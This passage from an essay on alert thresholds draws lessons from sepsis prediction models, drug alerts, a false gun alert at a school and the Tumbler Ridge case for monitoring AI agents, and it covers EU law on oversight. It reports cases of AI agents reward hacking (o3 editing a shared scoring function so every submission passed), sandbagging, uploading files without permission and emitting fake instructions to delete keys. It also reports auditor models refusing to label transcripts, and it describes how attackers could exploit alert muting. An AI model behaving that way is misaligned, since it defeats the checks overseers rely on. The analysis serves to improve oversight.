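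The last column shows the number of patients the researchers had to leave out. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count had no usable score. If these cases count as misses, the model caught about half of all sepsis cases, and only 42% in Michigan. An evaluation of an AI monitor would similarly overstate the monitor's performance if it left out transcripts for which the monitor returned no score.

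The score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) that it isn't an absolute probability. Anyone who read it as one would expect at least 37% of the patients flagged at Emory to have sepsis, but only 25% did. Precision was below the threshold in all four systems.

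Repeated scoring contributes to this gap. The typical patient in Michigan had 93 scores, and a single high score was enough for an alert. If each score had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, about 9% of patients without sepsis who had 93 scores would get at least one false alarm. Scores for the same patient are not independent, so the increase would be smaller. A monitor that scores every step of a long agent transcript has the same problem.

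Repeated scoring also makes it hard to say how good the model is. Tuttle and colleagues ran the standard, untuned version silently at three hospitals near Boston, with a threshold of 25. When they used each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. They then checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears. By that measure, the AUROC was 0.62 and the precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell less for the tuned versions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour limit.

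Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those left would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which then mutes the later, correct ones. Part of the drop may come from their definition of a false alert, which includes a warning ten hours before sepsis even if a doctor could have used it. But muting is still dangerous if staff dismiss the first alert and the patient gets worse while further alerts are muted.

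According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first despite its poor results.

### Alerts that were followed by fewer deaths

None of these validations tested whether alerts saved lives. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, tried to test this for a different model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before its introduction with 1,152 from the five months after. In the second period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of earlier trends. The researchers therefore estimate that 22 more patients survived.

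Only 0.8 percentage points of that difference come from a fall in actual mortality, which was 10.3% among patients with sepsis before COMPOSER. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not check whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

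Still, several features of the design could explain a benefit. The alerts went to nurses, who open patients' charts often and could decide whether to call a doctor. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, too few to cause much fatigue. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding, and in more than half of cases they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner, although nurses were probably quickest to call a doctor about patients who were obviously ill.

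COMPOSER can also withhold a score. It marks a case as "indeterminate" if the data look unlike its training data, for instance because of errors or missing values (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). Boussina and colleagues say this had earlier reduced false alarms by 75%.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of a much cruder score. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert appeared if a patient met at least two of three criteria, which covered breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It first ran on every ward without staff seeing it. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began to show it to staff. After adjustment, the risk of dying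 in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when staff could see the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so the pandemic could have affected the early and late periods differently. Patients in the visible-alert group also met the criteria less often (14.6% compared with 17.6%), so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Random order and statistical adjustment reduce these problems but don't fully remove them.

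The checklist flagged almost as large a share of patients as the Epic model had in Michigan, so a low alert rate can't explain the result. The staff's response to alerts may explain more. NEJM Clinician reports that the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were expected to acknowledge and document it, and that staff were trained in how to respond. Within 12 hours of an alert, patients in the visible-alert group were more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered. The modest score was useful when it led to a definite action, though a better one might have helped further.

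### Drug warnings and severity

People may not follow an alert even when they have to respond to it. Prescribing software warns doctors when, for instance, a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Many overrides are reasonable, for example when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

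One remedy is to interrupt doctors in proportion to the danger. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One showed every warning the same way. The other sorted warnings into three levels, and doctors could not continue past the most severe ones without removing one of the drugs. Doctors at the second hospital complied with 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the first.

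The software guaranteed that 100%, so it is little evidence of doctors' attention. Doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe warnings, so that result is more informative. They complied with 29% of these warnings at the hospital with levels and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and compliance isn't the same as preventing injuries. But an overseer of AI agents could copy the approach by blocking the few actions that are never acceptable and interrupting people only for actions that could do serious damage. The levels should depend on what the action could do rather than on the monitor's score.

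### What carries over to AI monitors

The sepsis studies give overseers good reason to test a monitor where they will use it. Four health systems with the same software and local tuning needed very different thresholds, even though patients weren't trying to avoid detection, as an AI model might. Running a monitor silently first, as the Saudi hospitals did, would let an AI company measure alert volume and precision before reviewers have to deal with the alerts.

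The trial's measure of success would be harder to copy. Suppose a company split 60,000 transcripts equally between an old and a new review process, and 0.1% of them were harmful. If the old process let all 30 of its harmful transcripts through and the new one stopped 15% of its 30, the new one would still let through about 25. Chance could easily produce that difference. The company would need far more traffic or a set of planted attacks to detect the improvement.

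Some ways of reducing alarms are safe in hospitals only because patients don't adapt to them. Switching off a redundant heart alarm doesn't make that heart problem more common, but if an AI company stops alerting on a type of action, attackers who find out will use that type of action. If a pipeline mutes alerts about an agent for eight hours after a reviewer dismisses one, an attacker can set off an alert with something harmless, then do damage while alerts are muted. Muting only exact repeats of the alert the reviewer checked would be safer.

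Delaying alarms works in hospitals because many problems, such as a brief dip in a baby's oxygen level, correct themselves. An agent may also take only seconds to send a password to an outsider, but the harm remains. Delaying the alert helps in that case only if the pipeline also holds the action.

When COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate", it withholds the unreliable alert. An AI monitor that can't judge a transcript should instead send it to another check. Emergency department staff are already looking after the patient, so they may still notice sepsis without an alert. But the monitor may be the only check on an unfamiliar transcript, which may look unfamiliar because someone has disguised an attack.

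Hospitals also find out sooner than AI companies what they missed. Wong and colleagues at Michigan could count 1,709 missed cases because sepsis eventually showed up in patients' records. Their labels were still imperfect, since they counted sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. They could not count untreated cases, and an alert could look correct because it had led a doctor to order both. This problem is worse for AI companies, because a successful attack may leave no sign that anyone recognises.

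A nurse who doubts an alarm can examine the patient and get evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor. But a reviewer who opens a transcript may see only the text that the monitor scored, including the agent's own account of what it did. The closest equivalent to examining the patient is checking the files, payments or access logs that the agent could have changed, preferably using records that it could not edit.

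## AI monitors in use: alert volumes, incidents and legal duties

OpenAI monitors the AI agents that its own staff build and use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes four automated layers of monitoring. The first and cheapest to run uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. A language model then reviews activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond to what remains, ideally before an incident gets worse. OpenAI reportedly also passes on a random 5% of unflagged activity.

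The order makes sense because each layer reduces the work for the next. A probe takes little enough compute to run on everything, whereas an investigating agent may have to read a very long transcript and look up what happened in other systems.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The miss rate for harm in those runs was therefore 100% at every layer, whatever the thresholds. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

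### The system in March 2026

The version that OpenAI described in March 2026 was simpler. A single language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checked 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The remaining traffic, under 0.1%, came mostly from custom or local set-ups. The model could read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and the system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. According to a researcher who worked on the system, OpenAI in practice checked each transcript several times with different monitors, some of them older models.

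OpenAI found agents trying to upload files to the public internet, but no real cases of sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability). The monitor flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report what they happen to notice, and the monitor could still miss most of what agents do that employees don't see.

One of the alerts shows why it's hard to give a precision figure for such a system. An automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to answer with text made to look like the user's instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to attack. The alert was correct if the monitor is supposed to find dangerous output, but probably false if it is supposed to find agents with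 harmful aims. Hospitals similarly got very different percentages of useful alarms because they defined "useful" differently.

### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured what misbehaviour AI auditors can catch, using MALT, a collection of transcripts in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour by leading AI models working on METR's benchmark tasks. METR had tested AI auditors on MALT in October 2025. A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

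At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 noticed that its program shared a software library with the program that graded it. o3 edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and described the plan in its reasoning. Every auditor agreed with the human label.

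The sandbagging figure is harder to apply to real agents. In most of those transcripts, researchers had told the model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. An agent that sandbags without being told to might leave different or fewer traces.

Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company that upgraded its auditor without changing the prompt could therefore stop getting verdicts.

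Hall and Thompson found that the more real problems they tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to review. Suppose a company audits 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which involve sandbagging. At the measured rates, the auditor would raise 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones.

Adding layers removes the false alarms but also some true ones. The table assumes four layers that each pass on 80% of the harmful transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones they receive. These illustrative rates come from the sandbagging test, and OpenAI's layers may do better or worse.

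| After layer | Harmful transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left | Precision | Harmful transcripts lost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 250 | 20% | 36 |
| 3 | 51 | 12 | 80% | 49 |
| 4 | 41 | 1 | 99% | 59 |

This chain would lose 59 of the 100 harmful transcripts before the last queue. People at the end would see 42 transcripts, almost all of them harmful, and could easily conclude that the monitoring works very well, but high precision in the last queue is not evidence of a low miss rate.

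The table also assumes that the layers make independent mistakes. If they tend to flag the same harmless transcripts, more false alarms get through. If they tend to miss the same harmful transcripts, later layers lose fewer of the ones the first layer caught, because the first layer has already missed the difficult cases.

An overseer can learn something about the losses by randomly sampling unflagged activity. In this example, the first layer leaves 94,925 transcripts unflagged. A 5% sample would add about 4,746 of them to the 5,075 that the second layer already reads, nearly doubling the total to 9,821. On average, the sample would include one of the 20 harmful transcripts that the first layer missed, with a 36% chance of including none. Like the random audits described earlier, the sample is therefore useful mainly for estimating the miss rate, which here would take many such batches.

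### Counting misbehaviour without finding every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem feasible where it's very important to catch nearly every case. They think the same auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average. The reason is that an overseer who knows an auditor's error rates can subtract the expected false alarms. If the auditor flags a share $f$ of transcripts, catches a share $h$ of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate $\alpha$, the share that is harmful is

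$$\pi = \frac{f-\alpha}{h-\alpha}$$

Suppose the auditor flags 8% of transcripts, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Overseers can then calculate, without reading any of the flagged transcripts, that the share of transcripts that are harmful, $\pi$, is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%.

This method is much less accurate when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of transcripts are harmful, and the false-positive rate on live traffic is 5.2%, not the 5% measured on the benchmark. The auditor would flag about 5.27% of transcripts, and the formula would estimate that 0.37% are harmful, nearly four times the true figure. The same error of 0.2 percentage points in $\alpha$ would hardly matter if 4% of transcripts were harmful. The method therefore suits common problems such as reward hacking on difficult tasks better than rare ones such as sabotage, unless people also check a sample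 of the flags.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In 2026, METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents took part. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. METR's small team could not read all this, so it had to give most of the analysis to AI auditors. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and the analysis cost roughly \$400,000.

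If the whole cost went on the transcripts, each one cost about \$300. Investigating the 4,995 false alarms in the earlier example would then cost about \$1.5 million. Ordinary transcripts are far shorter, but the figure helps explain why a company would use its investigating agents only on what cheaper layers have already flagged.

According to METR's report, as quoted by Hall and Thompson, its analysts were often unreliable and may have made errors that the team didn't catch. The team thought the analysts' biases had probably influenced its own impressions. It had no safeguard against deceptive analysts.

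METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the ..." whose transcript it was reviewing. A reviewer with this tendency is most likely to fail when the agent has made a harmful action sound reasonable. Running the same model again would probably repeat the mistake, and the agreement would make the verdict look more reliable than it is. A different model might help, but it could have the same tendency. Checking records of what the agent changed would be safer.

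Hall and Thompson also raise a concern they have not yet tested, that a model may be lenient towards other models from the same company. Some people raised a similar objection to OpenAI's March system, in which the company's newest model reviewed its newest agents. OpenAI's researchers replied that the main problem they saw was agents being too eager to finish their task, and that the most capable monitor was on balance the best choice for finding it. That seems right for clumsy misbehaviour that a more capable monitor would recognise, but it is less reassuring about faults that the monitor and the agent share.

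### A gun alert that staff had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. He had no weapon. The system, made by Omnilert, scans images from the schools' security cameras and sends an alert when it detects what might be a firearm.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives an official timeline. BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun* adds an earlier step, in which Omnilert's reviewers verified the image before passing it to the school district.

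| Time | Who acted | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the alert | Omnilert's software | Detected a possible firearm |
| Before the alert | Omnilert's reviewers | Verified the image |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the police department | Cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
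| 7:23 p.m. | Police | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The people responsible for judging the alert did so correctly in about two minutes. The mistake came eleven minutes later from the principal, whose copy of the alert was meant only for information. According to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported in The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, the principal received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

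This resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which someone follows a system without consulting contrary evidence, but the principal did look at the image and try to reach the safety staff. The cancellation was available on the same phone, but the phone displayed it in a way that was easy to miss. Teaching the principal to trust AI less would have done little to fix that display problem.

The Banner reports that the district had received thousands of alerts since it bought the system in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. An alert nobody has reviewed is therefore very unlikely to need the police. This figure isn't quite the system's precision, since an alert could correctly identify a gun that posed no threat, and it doesn't count guns the cameras missed. Even at a probability of 1%, a principal who believes that ignoring a real gun is over a hundred times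 as bad as a needless police visit could reasonably call the police. The main problem in this case was that the principal didn't know trained staff had already looked at the image and lowered that probability much further.

Neither the district's timeline nor The Banner's account of the inspector general's findings mentions a confidence score. The software must have had some rule for deciding when to send an alert, but the people who handled the alert afterwards seem to have acted on it and the image. By the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which no longer mentioned an alert. A better-calibrated score would have helped them only if someone had passed it on, along with the news that staff had cancelled the alert.

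Omnilert told the BBC that the process had "functioned as intended". The cancellation did, but Omnilert's own reviewers had verified an image that the district's staff rejected within two minutes. A company spokesperson blamed the original error on the way a bag of crisps was lit and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand.

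Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people should get alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. It would be simpler to send alerts only to people who can act on them. Anyone else could get a message after the alert has been reviewed, with the outcome in the first line.

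### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026), but had not told the police.

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. According to her letter, OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not refer the case because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning",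 its standard for referral at the time.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that staff debated whether to contact the police. Who made the decision is now in dispute. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia also sued in September 2026. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

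In both versions, the monitor flagged the case and people decided whether to refer it. O'Leary mentions no score, and nothing in the letter suggests that reviewers gave the case too little weight because the monitor's confidence seemed low. The "threshold" for a referral was a written standard that people applied after reading the conversations, not a number that the monitor's output had to reach, so recalibrating the monitor would not have changed the outcome.

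Automated detection did fail to catch the attacker's second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company learned of the account only after the police had released the attacker's name. O'Leary promises to strengthen that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds that automated systems use to detect possible violence.

OpenAI has also changed its standard for referrals. Reviewers can now refer users even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. DW reported that Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

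In hindsight, the company should clearly have referred this account to the police, but it is harder to say how many others it should refer. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users later attack someone. Referring all 5,000 would give the police 4,995 needless cases. Under the earlier rule for action thresholds, referring them all would still be right if missing an attack were more than 999 times as bad as a needless referral, and if the police could act on the reports. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. But needless referrals can do real damage, as the armed response in Baltimore County showed, and 5,000 reports a year might lead the police to ignore them.

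A standard such as "credible and imminent" does not specify any of these numbers. Reviewers can apply it more easily, but it is difficult to check because nobody can tell what probability of an attack it corresponds to. An overseer could estimate this probability by asking reviewers to write down a probability for each case before applying the standard, then comparing their referrals with the ratio the company is willing to defend.

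### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some of these measures into the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, carries out others.

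The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
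- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A similar rule in Baltimore County would have required the principal to find a second person before calling the police, and that person might have known of the cancellation. The rule could also delay the police by minutes when a gun is real.

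Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority could matter as much as attention. If the claims about Tumbler Ridge are correct, the people who read the conversations reached the right conclusion but could not act on it.

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

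The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, education, critical infrastructure and parts of law enforcement. It doesn't specifically include monitors that check chatbot conversations or a company's own agents, so Article 14 will not automatically apply to most of the systems discussed here. A monitor could still be relevant to Article 14 if the provider of a high-risk system uses it to help make oversight possible.

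The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it does not explicitly require calibrated scores. The duty to enable correct interpretation may partly cover calibration, because an overseer can't interpret a score of 0.98 correctly without knowing how often items with that score turn out to be harmful. A provider that displays the score without this frequency would have trouble arguing that it had met the duty.

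### Whether awareness is enough

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), question whether it is enough for the law to make people aware of automation bias. They argue that the bias also arises from a system's design and the setting where it is used, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address these causes. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets and how much time is allowed for each. They also expect the duty to enable awareness to be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual contains a warning, but it would struggle to prove that a particular reviewer was unaware of the bias at a given time.

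The experiments with warnings support much of this criticism. In Vicente and Matute's study, a general warning reduced errors, but warned participants still did worse than people without AI. Those sessions were short, and a warning read during training two years ago would probably reduce errors less.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

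Awareness is only one of the Act's five items, and the first paragraph requires oversight to be effective. A regulator could interpret "effective" as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's forthcoming technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. The standards could require measurements, such as the share of known mistakes that reviewers correct at their normal workload. Without such measurements, a company could meet the awareness requirement by briefly covering automation bias in staff training.

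### Data protection and nominal reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

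Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Oversight has to be meaningful, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the idea to scores in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay a loan and sold it to banks, which made the final decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud or abuse scores to clients who close accounts because of them, if losing the account affects the user seriously enough. Calling the score a recommendation would not by itself exempt the company,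 because the court looked at how much influence the score had in practice.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Agreement rates are easy to record, but they don't reliably show whether a reviewer is assessing the output. If a monitor's verdicts are right 99% of the time, a diligent reviewer will agree with it in about 99% of cases, almost as often as one who approves everything. Similarly, if less than 1% of a gun detector's alerts need the police, a reviewer who cancels every alert out of habit will have almost the same record as one who studies each image. Mixing alerts with known answers into the queue would tell the two apart.
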